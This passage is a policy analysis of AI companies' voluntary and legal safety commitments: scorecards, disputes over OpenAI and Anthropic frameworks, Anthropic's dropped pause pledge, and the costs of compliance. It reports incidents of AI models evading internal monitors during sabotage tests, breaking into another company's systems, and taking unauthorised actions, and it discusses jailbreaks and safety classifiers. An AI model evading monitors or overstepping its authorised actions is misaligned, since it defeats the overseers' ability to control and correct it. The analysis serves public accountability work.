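Outsiders could easily check whether companies had published a framework by the Seoul deadline of February 2025. That month the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the 16 original signatories had not fully kept their commitments, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). By November, 8 of the 20 companies that had signed by then, including all three Chinese ones, had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

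Stelling and colleagues name only six companies that had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung account for the difference, since they appear neither among these six nor among the 12 publishers. On either count, a substantial share of signatories missed a step that requires little more than writing a document. IBM and Samsung could surely afford to write one. A company might avoid publishing a framework because it would then have to follow it, or because it does not expect to build models dangerous enough to need one.

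Outsiders will find it harder to score adherence to the EU Code of Practice, because signatories send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and need not publish them in full. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a study from Oxford University, collected passages from company documents that matched measures in a draft of the Code. Companies had already described many such practices, but the study does not assess whether any of them comply.

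### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes the broadest of these scorecards. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts graded each company in each area from A to F, based on public documents, test results and the companies' answers to a questionnaire.

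Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. More than a year after the Seoul deadline, Z.ai still had not published a framework, and the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full one.

The index grades both documents and conduct. Its grades for safety frameworks are mostly based on documents, while test results show how the models behave. The experts applied their own view of adequate safety when grading companies, so the index does not measure whether companies keep their commitments. A company that promised very little could keep every promise and still fail, and DeepSeek got an F although it never signed the Seoul commitments.

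A company's safety framework can earn a higher grade even as the company weakens a central promise, so the grade alone doesn't show whether its promises have become more reliable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic's framework a C+. The July 2026 edition raised the grade to a B−, praising the framework as comparatively detailed and noting its commitments to outside audits. The same edition reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds.

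### Why scores cannot separate cost from enforcement

Scorecards help identify missing documents, vague promises and large differences between companies. They can also show that no company has publicly demonstrated that it keeps all its commitments. But they provide little evidence of what companies do in private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, describes outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks as limited because most frameworks are new, public information is scarce and there are no standardised external audits. It also notes a lack of evidence on how far companies meet voluntary commitments and what obstacles they face.

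Even accurate scores would not show whether high compliance costs or weak enforcement caused the failures. In the four-term model, a broken promise means only that compliance cost more than the expected penalty and the moral cost combined. A regulator could have changed the outcome by lowering the cost of compliance or raising the expected penalty, and the score does not show which would have been easier.

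To estimate the effect of enforcement, researchers would need to compare companies or commitments that faced different penalties. All 16 companies in Wang and colleagues' study had made the same non-binding promises, and the White House had set up no way to monitor them. Some broken commitments were more likely to be exposed than others, but those commitments also tended to be cheaper to keep. Public reporting costs little and anyone can notice when it is missing, while protecting model weights is expensive and outsiders can see very little of it. The higher score for public reporting could therefore be due to its low cost, its visibility or both.

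Scores are also hard to compare over time. California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow their frameworks since January 2026, but an improvement since then would not necessarily reflect the threat of fines. The law also set out what a framework must cover, which may have made the task clearer, and it added paperwork. The available scorecards aren't consistent enough to measure the change either. The AI Safety Index had 35 indicators in its winter edition and 37 in its summer edition, which also covered one more company.

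Repeating the 2024 scoring with the same 30 indicators would be more informative than creating another scorecard. Researchers could check whether large developers had improved more on commitments that SB 53 now enforces, such as publishing risk assessments, than on those it does not, such as rewarding people who report flaws. They would still need to compare commitments of similar cost and visibility, and to get evidence from inside the companies about commitments that outsiders cannot observe.

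## Cases of commitments kept, missed, disputed and rewritten

Individual cases show why companies miss their commitments better than scorecards do. In the best-documented cases, short deadlines, unclear wording and weak record-keeping explain most of the small lapses. The largest change happened for a different reason. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low, mainly because it thought that being the only company to keep such a promise would be too burdensome and achieve too little.

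A company may break a commitment because the wording was unclear, its staff had too much work, the deadline was too short, or the promised conduct was too expensive. The company usually supplies the explanation, and confusion is less embarrassing to admit than unwillingness. It therefore helps to look at what the company did next, since one that was only confused or busy has little reason to leave the work undone after someone points out the omission.

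### Anthropic's small lapses in 2024

In October 2024, Anthropic reported four lapses from its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy:

- It had promised to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months, but the latest round finished three days late.
- It had replaced the tasks in its autonomy tests without amending the policy, which one reading of an ambiguous passage required.
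- Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step.
- In one area, the tests could not establish the safety margin that the policy called for, a sixfold buffer between a model's current scale and a dangerous one.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. Time pressure made the tests late, and Anthropic thought the extra days had improved them. The problem with the autonomy tests was wording. Workload or poor tracking probably explains why some techniques were missing, the most worrying lapse because an incomplete test can miss a dangerous ability. The safety margin lapse fits none of the usual causes, since Anthropic had promised a measurement that its methods could not provide.

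Simpler rules were a suitable fix for most of these problems. Anthropic clarified the ambiguous passages and began tracking gaps in its tests. It also doubled the testing interval to six months, saying the three-month deadline had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. The change may well have improved the tests, but a longer deadline also makes a company look more reliable even if its conduct stays the same. The list of problems came from Anthropic's own review, so it may leave out more embarrassing lapses.

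### Google's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card, its name for a system card, until the middle of April. Google had promised in the White House commitments to publish a report on each significant new model, including its safety tests. It told critics that the first version was only an experimental release and that it had already tested the model for safety. The card was short, and a fuller technical report came later.

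Calling the release experimental made little difference to the public, who could use the model either way. If Google had finished its tests, it only had to write up the results, and the delay would come down to workload and time pressure. But holding back the model until the card was ready would have been expensive, so even a document that takes little work can impose a substantive cost if the release has to wait for it. A standard template might have shortened the delay, and a clear definition of "release" would have settled whether the promise applied.

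### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as having High cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The model passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's tests, which covered hacking challenges, flaws in web applications and attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had High capability, but classified it that way as a precaution because it could not rule this out.

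Within days, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53, which could bring a fine. OpenAI disputed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The framework required special safeguards for models with High cybersecurity capability, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before release.

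OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if the cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the system card. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, found no ambiguity in the same documents. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

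Clearer wording would have prevented the dispute, but OpenAI might still have released the model without the safeguards. If OpenAI had plainly written that High cyber capability alone required the safeguards, it would have had to build them, delay the release or change the rule. It clarified the wording only in the document it published with the model, when the stricter reading would have meant more work or a delay.

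OpenAI was also more cautious about cybersecurity than about autonomy. It had no definitive test for long-range autonomy either, but it relied on indirect tests and its experts' judgement to conclude that the model fell short. That conclusion may have been right, but it also spared OpenAI the burden of the disputed safeguards, which a more cautious conclusion would have triggered.

The cause could therefore be unclear wording, the cost of compliance or both. An auditor with access to internal messages might be able to tell by checking how OpenAI's staff understood the sentence before the release depended on it.

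### Two frameworks and no risk tiers

By September 2026 OpenAI was using two frameworks. The Preparedness Framework defines the company's own approach to severe risks. OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to meet the requirements of SB 53 and to summarise its framework under the EU Code.

In the newer document, OpenAI commits to estimating risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and to reviewing the tiers before accepting any remaining risk. It defines three tiers each for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has not yet defined tiers for a fourth category, harmful manipulation.

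The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had since released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without giving any of them a tier in any category. Forlini (2026) confirmed in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards did not mention the tiers. OpenAI had instead reported its results under the Preparedness Framework. It told Fortune it was confident it complied with SB 53. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations.

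This looks partly like a paperwork problem. OpenAI defines Tier 2 for cyberattacks in almost the same words as its High capability level, and Tier 3 closely resembles its Critical level. It had already rated Astra as Critical, so it could have given the cyber tier in one line. OpenAI can also argue that the phrase "where appropriate and practicable" means it never promised a tier for every model. It may also have assigned tiers internally without publishing them.

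The missing tier for loss of control is harder to explain this way. The Preparedness Framework has no such category, according to the Midas Project, so OpenAI could not convert an existing rating. One sign of Tier 2 is that a model can reliably avoid detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. To assign a tier, OpenAI would have had to decide whether "sometimes" was close enough to "reliably", and a higher tier could have required more safeguards. An oversight is also less likely after three releases without a tier.

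### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

Anthropic had long presented its Responsible Scaling Policy as a promise to hold back dangerous models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if necessary, whatever its competitors did.

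The policy did contain an escape clause. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research group GovAI, Anthropic could at first loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but from 2024 it could also do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic kept the promise the first time it became demanding. The policy required stricter safeguards (ASL-3) for models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic activated them in May 2025, when it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite, argued that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) without something like the policy.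 If he is right, a public promise can change a company's conduct even when nobody can fine the company for breaking it.

But in the same month, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that weapon-makers were more likely to get unguarded access through a jailbreak than through theft by an employee. Karnofsky recalled that employees had disagreed about whether the standard covered skilled colleagues with access to the model weights, and he thought protecting against them would have been unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic therefore kept its commitment partly by choosing the less demanding reading of an unclear standard.

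Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry recommendations if other companies do not.

| Dangerous capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
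| Helping people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert teams make new types of these weapons | Apply safeguards of that strength to more uses and advise governments on early detection | Make the same case for well-resourced groups, probably with Security Level 4 |
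| Sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets | Report on the systems' abilities, the monitoring and the risk | Make a strong case that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating or greatly speeding up research, including AI research | Start ambitious security projects, keep records of all critical development work, and improve alignment assessments and red-teaming | Make a strong case that state-backed attackers and malicious insiders cannot misuse the models and that the models lack dangerous goals, probably with Security Level 4 |

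Security Level 4 is a standard from the think tank RAND, meant to protect model weights from state-level attackers. Anthropic had previously committed to it for more capable models. Anthropic did not remove any safeguard already in place, but Williams and Freund point out that it used to start with strong protections and could weaken them if competitors had weaker ones, whereas it now starts with weaker protections and strengthens them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

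Anthropic still promises to delay its models in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case Anthropic will delay until it can match them. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions apply, so outsiders will find it even harder to identify a breach.

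The new policy also added ways for outsiders to follow what Anthropic does. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. Unlike most system cards, these reports also cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than the public ones. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on risks that competitors already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the report.

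Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to report whether it meets them.

### Why Anthropic gave up the promise to pause

Anthropic's main argument was that if one company paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

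Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its tests were less conclusive than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but even a large laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Governments had also acted slowly, and no single company could provide some safeguards that later models might need. RAND described the highest of its own security levels as "currently not possible".

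Anthropic said it had introduced ASL-3 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company" but doubted that this would remain true at higher levels. According to Karnofsky, its leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the matching safeguards ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar.

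Karnofsky also thought that the old promise distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. Finding that a model had passed a threshold might lead to a long pause, so the company had a reason to avoid that finding. This is a serious problem for any commitment where the company both runs the test and bears the consequences of a bad result. A heavier penalty for breaking the promise would not solve it, and might make staff even more reluctant to conclude that a model was dangerous.

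The timing supports the view that cost mattered. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Reaching it would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced this threshold with a much higher one, so Anthropic was no longer committed to making that case. It may still have done much of the same work, since it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by its latest model as a precaution, and its Risk Reports cover similar ground.

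### The case against version 3.0

Williams and Freund worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. When Anthropic had promised to pause, such a release would have been embarrassing and attracted public and perhaps regulatory attention. They doubt that a Risk Report would cause the same reaction, even if Anthropic called the risk unacceptable in the report and released the model anyway.

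They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without becoming more transparent. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped such pledges, but they faced many of the same pressures and may not have been following Anthropic.

The added transparency has limits too. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from the public reports. Version 3.0 required an outside review only if a report covered a highly capable model and omitted information that a reader would need to judge the risk.

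Williams and Freund also suggest promises that would not have held Anthropic back much, such as setting a minimum budget or number of staff for its safety goals, or requiring the board to approve the release of especially capable models. Competition therefore does not explain why Anthropic left these out. They would have reduced its freedom to change its mind, though, and Karnofsky's post suggests that Anthropic valued that freedom. He thought that rigid promises often turn out to be wrong as AI changes, and that staff then spend their time satisfying the wording instead of reducing the risk.

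Williams and Freund at first criticised the new policy but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. Their argument is a fair defence of Anthropic's candour, but it also implies that the earlier promise was unreliable.

Competition seems a strong reason not to promise a pause of several years, but a weaker reason to promise no pause at all, because a company could lose a few weeks and remain competitive. SB 53 would probably not have prevented the change, because the law lets developers revise their frameworks and Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

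### Revisions up to July 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in the next five months, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026):

- Version 3.1 (2 April) clarified the threshold for automated AI research and stated that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.
- Version 3.2 (29 April) let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and gave it the power to approve the reviewers.
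- Version 3.3 (26 May) changed the threshold for new types of chemical and biological weapons. Previously a model had to give expert-backed teams significant help. Now it has to be able to replace the rare specialists they would need.
- Version 3.4 (8 July) changed the threshold for automated AI research again. It also required Anthropic to disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report, but reduced the guaranteed readership of the full version from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

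Version 3.2 clearly strengthened outside checks. The new weapons threshold looks harder to reach, although Anthropic said the change was meant to match the real danger more closely. The repeated changes to the research threshold suggest that it is hard to word, and Anthropic admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". But when a company keeps redefining a threshold, outsiders have trouble telling whether its models have crossed it.

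Anthropic has met several of its non-binding goals. By April it had launched the promised security research projects and completed an internal report on data retention. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated red-teaming system finished in October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 target. According to the document, the system met the goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in the company's public reward programme combined. Anthropic also published its August *Risk Report* (2026), which devotes more than 60 pages to misaligned models. The company chose all these goals and graded itself on them, but meeting them shows that it follows through on some promises that need real work.

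### Expensive restraint at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI kept a more expensive commitment in August 2026, when it restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical cyber capability. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to protect a Critical model during development as well as at release. According to OpenAI, Astra did reach that level. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

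OpenAI isolated Astra more strictly, encrypted saved copies of it, monitored all its activity and required it to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. After releasing Astra on 3 September, OpenAI also monitored it for misaligned behaviour whenever customers used it with tools, at what the company called "significant compute cost".

The case is encouraging, but OpenAI did not say how much it spent or lost, and the restriction cannot have delayed the release by much more than a month. OpenAI had another reason to be careful, because several of its models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. It paused some training for two weeks in August as a result (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The incident may have influenced OpenAI as much as its framework did.

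Anthropic also slowed down, although it had dropped its promise to pause. It stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government test. It later delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the delay was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and was not a response to an incident. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

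Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

These delays show that a developer can slow down for weeks without a binding promise. They are weaker evidence that it would keep such a promise, because Anthropic chose when to pause and for how long. Conditions were also unusually favourable. The summer's incidents had alarmed the industry, OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to go public, and more than 1,100 employees of leading developers had asked the US government to help create a way to slow AI development. The two companies' summer pauses also came close together, which reduced how much ground either could lose to the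 other. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify.

### Which failures could help or audits have prevented?

Public cases are not a representative sample, so counting them by cause gives little indication of how common each cause is. Cases become public when a company reports itself or when outsiders can compare two public documents. Developers that publish detailed promises also give critics more to check, which may be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic appear so often.

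The table classifies the commitments that companies missed, allegedly missed or weakened.

| Case | Likely cause | Could a simpler process have prevented it? | Could an audit have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's late tests, 2024 | Time pressure | Yes, with a more realistic deadline | Unlikely |
| Anthropic's changed autonomy tests, 2024 | Unclear wording | Yes | Perhaps, by raising the ambiguity earlier |
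| Anthropic's incomplete tests, 2024 | Workload or poor tracking | Partly, with a checklist | Yes |
| Anthropic's missing safety margin, 2024 | Inadequate testing methods | No | No |
| Google's late model card, 2025 | Time pressure and the cost of delaying a release | Partly | Yes, if lateness brought a penalty |
| Anthropic's narrower security standard, 2025 | Substantive cost, time pressure and unclear wording | Partly | No |
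| OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Unclear wording, substantive cost or both | The dispute, but perhaps not the missing safeguards | Perhaps, before release |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2026 | Substantive cost | No | No |
| OpenAI's missing risk tiers, 2026 | Overlapping documents, and perhaps substantive cost for loss of control | Yes for cyberattacks, less clearly for loss of control | Yes |

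A simpler process would have helped most with the least serious lapses, such as tests that finished three days late. Auditors could have done more about incomplete tests and missing tiers, because they could have asked for the work before release. For GPT-5.3-Codex, they would also have needed the authority to decide what the disputed sentence meant.

Neither an audit nor a better template would have preserved Anthropic's promise to pause. An auditor would have found no breach, because Anthropic changed the policy openly and before the most demanding safeguards fell due. A better template would not have made a long pause cheaper. Anthropic's stated reasons for the change would still have held unless strong safeguards had been much less expensive or its competitors had faced the same requirements.

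## What the commitments cost to meet

The paperwork for AI safety commitments is cheap for a large developer. Published estimates range from tens of thousands of dollars a year to about €1.4 million per model, and the higher figure includes some extra testing. Doing what was promised can cost far more. Screening a leading developer's traffic for dangerous requests may take tens of millions of dollars a year, and a delayed release could cost billions in sales. This fits the companies' record, since Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because of the cost of a pause rather than the paperwork.

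Most of the available figures are estimates or guesses, and the few measurements come from the developers themselves.

### Estimates of the paperwork

The most specific estimate for an American frontier AI law comes from Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, an op-ed from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Rinehart prompted several leading language models with the text of New York's RAISE Act to estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year.

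These figures are closer to guesses than measurements, because nobody timed the work. Rinehart takes the wide range as a sign that the law's cost is unpredictable, but it may only mean that language models are bad at this task. The models were also given a stricter committee version of the bill, which required regular outside audits that the amended law New York eventually adopted does not. However, a count of staff hours leaves out the auditor's fee.

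In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, Rinehart (2025) had already tried the method on other rules, comparing three chatbots' answers with official estimates. One of the rules, which the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden, would have made developers of advanced models report to the government every quarter. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year in total across no more than 15 companies. That is about 333 hours each for 15 companies, or 1,000 each if only five had to report.

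For the same rule, Claude estimated 1,140 hours of compliance work per company in the first year, Grok 380 and ChatGPT 280. Rinehart concludes that officials tend to underestimate the burden. But ChatGPT's estimate was lower than the official figure, and no one can tell which estimate was closest without records of the time companies spent.

Industry groups, including TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, told the department that 5,000 hours was much too low. The chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company, guessing from outside the AI industry, suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Official estimates of paperwork are often poor, and they can be too low or too high. Rinehart notes that the US Government Accountability Office found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

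### What those hours cost in money

California's economists used three hourly wages to estimate the cost of a state privacy rule: $25.91 for office staff, $42.67 for compliance officers and $100.61 for lawyers. The average is $56.40. Applying these wages to the RAISE Act estimate gives the following first-year costs:

| Hourly wage | 1,070 hours | 2,810 hours | Higher figure as a share of $500 million |
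|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance officer, $42.67 | $46,000 | $120,000 | 0.02% |
| Average of the three, $56.40 | $60,000 | $158,000 | 0.03% |
| Lawyer, $100.61 | $108,000 | $283,000 | 0.06% |

The last column uses the revenue threshold above which California's SB 53 treats a frontier developer as large. Even if lawyers did all the work, the smallest company over that threshold would spend about 0.06% of its revenue on compliance. Frontier developers probably pay more than these wages, but at $1,000 an hour the total would be only $2.8 million, or 0.56% of that company's revenue.

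The burden is even smaller for the leading developers. Anthropic's revenue was $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). At that rate, the company takes in $283,000 in less than five minutes.

Paperwork requires expert time as well as money. Only a few people may understand a model's tests well enough to write about them, and they are likely to be busiest just before a release. A report that costs little can therefore still be late, as Google's model card was in 2025.

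### An estimate for each model

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo from an AI governance nonprofit, estimates the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, the strictest proposal for general-purpose models then under negotiation. It compares this cost with the total investment needed to build a model, which it measures by the number of computing operations used in training.

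| Cost per model | Model trained with 10^24 operations | Model trained with 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Extra internal evaluations | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| Outside evaluation | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €823,662 | €1,414,243 |
| Share of investment in the model | 1.34% | 0.07% |

The internal evaluations for the smaller model would take five full-time staff three months. Two would be researchers earning €424,906 a year, the highest salary The Future Society found in a job advertisement. The other three would be legal or operations staff earning €200,000 a year. The memo assumes the work takes a third longer for every tenfold increase in computing.

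The outside evaluators would charge $3,000 a day and work ten days a month, for one month on the smaller model and three on the larger. The developer would also pay a flat €30,000 and assign its own staff to help. For the larger model, these staff account for almost half the cost of each outside evaluation. The Future Society also assumed that 90% of the largest models would fail the first evaluation and need a second.

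These are rough calculations based on interviews, job advertisements and fees in other industries. The memo counts only costs that the Act would add to existing practice, and most of its assumptions lean towards a high cost. But the percentages look small because they are shares of investment, which includes the full purchase price of chips that a company can reuse for later models. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* puts the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million in 2023. As a share of that amount, The Future Society's total would be about 1.5% instead of 0.07%.

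Rinehart opposed the RAISE Act, while The Future Society wanted stricter European rules. Both had reason to choose assumptions that favoured their side, yet both estimated costs that a large developer could easily afford.

Neither estimate covers the final version of SB 53 or the EU's Code of Practice. SB 53 probably requires less than either set of rules the estimates cover. A developer can put the required risk summaries in a system card it would publish anyway. Legislators also removed a requirement for independent audits from an earlier version of the bill, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

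### Testing today's models

Developers now test some models much more heavily than The Future Society assumed. The longest outside evaluation it assumed takes 30 working days of an expert's time, or about 240 hours. Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had outside organisations and its own teams try to defeat the model's safeguards for "thousands of hours in total", according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

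At The Future Society's rate of $3,000 a day, each thousand hours would cost $375,000, so even 9,000 hours would cost about $3.4 million. Anthropic may have paid only part of this, because the testers included the American and British governments. The estimate also excludes the tests' computing costs and any delay they caused to the release. Still, expert testing seems a modest expense for a company of Anthropic's size.

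### The falling cost of safety classifiers

A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks a model's inputs and outputs and blocks dangerous exchanges. Anthropic trained its classifiers on artificial examples based on written rules about what to allow. In its tests, they cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

The first version of the classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the share of requests refused by 0.38 percentage points, according to published figures collected in *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design. Anthropic later put the extra computing at about 1% and, over a month of use, found that the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests. Per million requests, that would be a fall from about 3,800 extra refusals to 500 wrong ones.

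The later figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the 1% estimate is for traffic on Claude Opus 4, the 0.05% comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the two refusal rates measure slightly different things. But the improvement is probably too large for these differences to explain most of it.

The refusal figures come from real traffic, but the 23.7% is an estimate based on prices. *Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2025 paper that introduced the system, describes how Anthropic sampled 1,000 exchanges from its chatbot and counted the tokens (pieces of words) that the model and the classifiers would process. Anthropic then priced these tokens at the rates it charged customers for models of each size. The result is a good guide to the real cost only if Anthropic's profit margin is similar on large and small models.

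One way to save computing is to screen all traffic with a small classifier and send only suspicious exchanges to a stronger one, but the stronger classifier then never sees the dangerous exchanges that the first one misses. *Exstill* describes a similar arrangement at OpenAI, which uses small, fast classifiers to select what its slower reasoning system examines. A safeguard that costs less to run may therefore be better, weaker or just more efficient.

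Refusals can also cost more than the percentages suggest, because the people most affected may be valuable customers, such as security researchers whose legitimate work resembles an attack. Anthropic acknowledged that many users had complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad. The figures for older models do not show how often Fable 5 wrongly refuses requests.

### Safety costs and Anthropic's accounts

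According to Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing in October 2026, the company spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, so 1% of that spending was about $89 million. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculated from the filing that serving paying customers took at most 27% of the company's spending on computing. If that percentage applies to the whole $8.945 billion, serving those customers cost up to about $2.4 billion.

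Classifiers that added 1% to this amount would have cost up to about $24 million in six months. At the original 23.7%, they would have cost about $570 million. These are illustrations rather than costs Anthropic has reported, because they combine figures from different models and periods. They suggest that research on cheaper safeguards can save a developer far more than simplifying its paperwork can.

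The true cost could be higher if chips are scarce. Anthropic describes its computing capacity as "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has historically exceeded it, so a chip running a classifier could not serve another customer or help train the next model. If revenue is proportional to the capacity available for customers, giving up 1% of that capacity would have cost Anthropic about $163 million in revenue over the six months.

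The rest of Anthropic's computing, at least 73%, went to research, model development, internal use and free users. This share includes safety work, but the breakdown Gan uses does not list it separately. For modelling purposes, Gan assumes that a developer uses 5% of its computing for safety research, which would be about $450 million of Anthropic's six-month total. That figure does not show what Anthropic actually spent.

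In 2023, OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then for research on aligning superintelligent AI, spread over four years. A pledge of a specific amount is easier to audit than one to do "enough" research, but a company can still argue about which projects count.

Extra safety research also has to take computing from other uses. In Gan's model of a period of very rapid AI progress, moving one percentage point of a developer's computing from capability research to safety delays the end of that period by 0.11 months, or about three days. Taking the computing from customers avoids this delay but gives them less service. Gan finds that the developer loses less by cutting capability research when research takes up more than about 64% of all computing. Anthropic may be above that level, though the 73% figure also includes free users and internal use.

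A listed company must also consider what investors will accept. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) says the law requires the company to balance stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its directors can therefore justify some spending that reduces profits. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety.

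### Security and delay, the costs without a price

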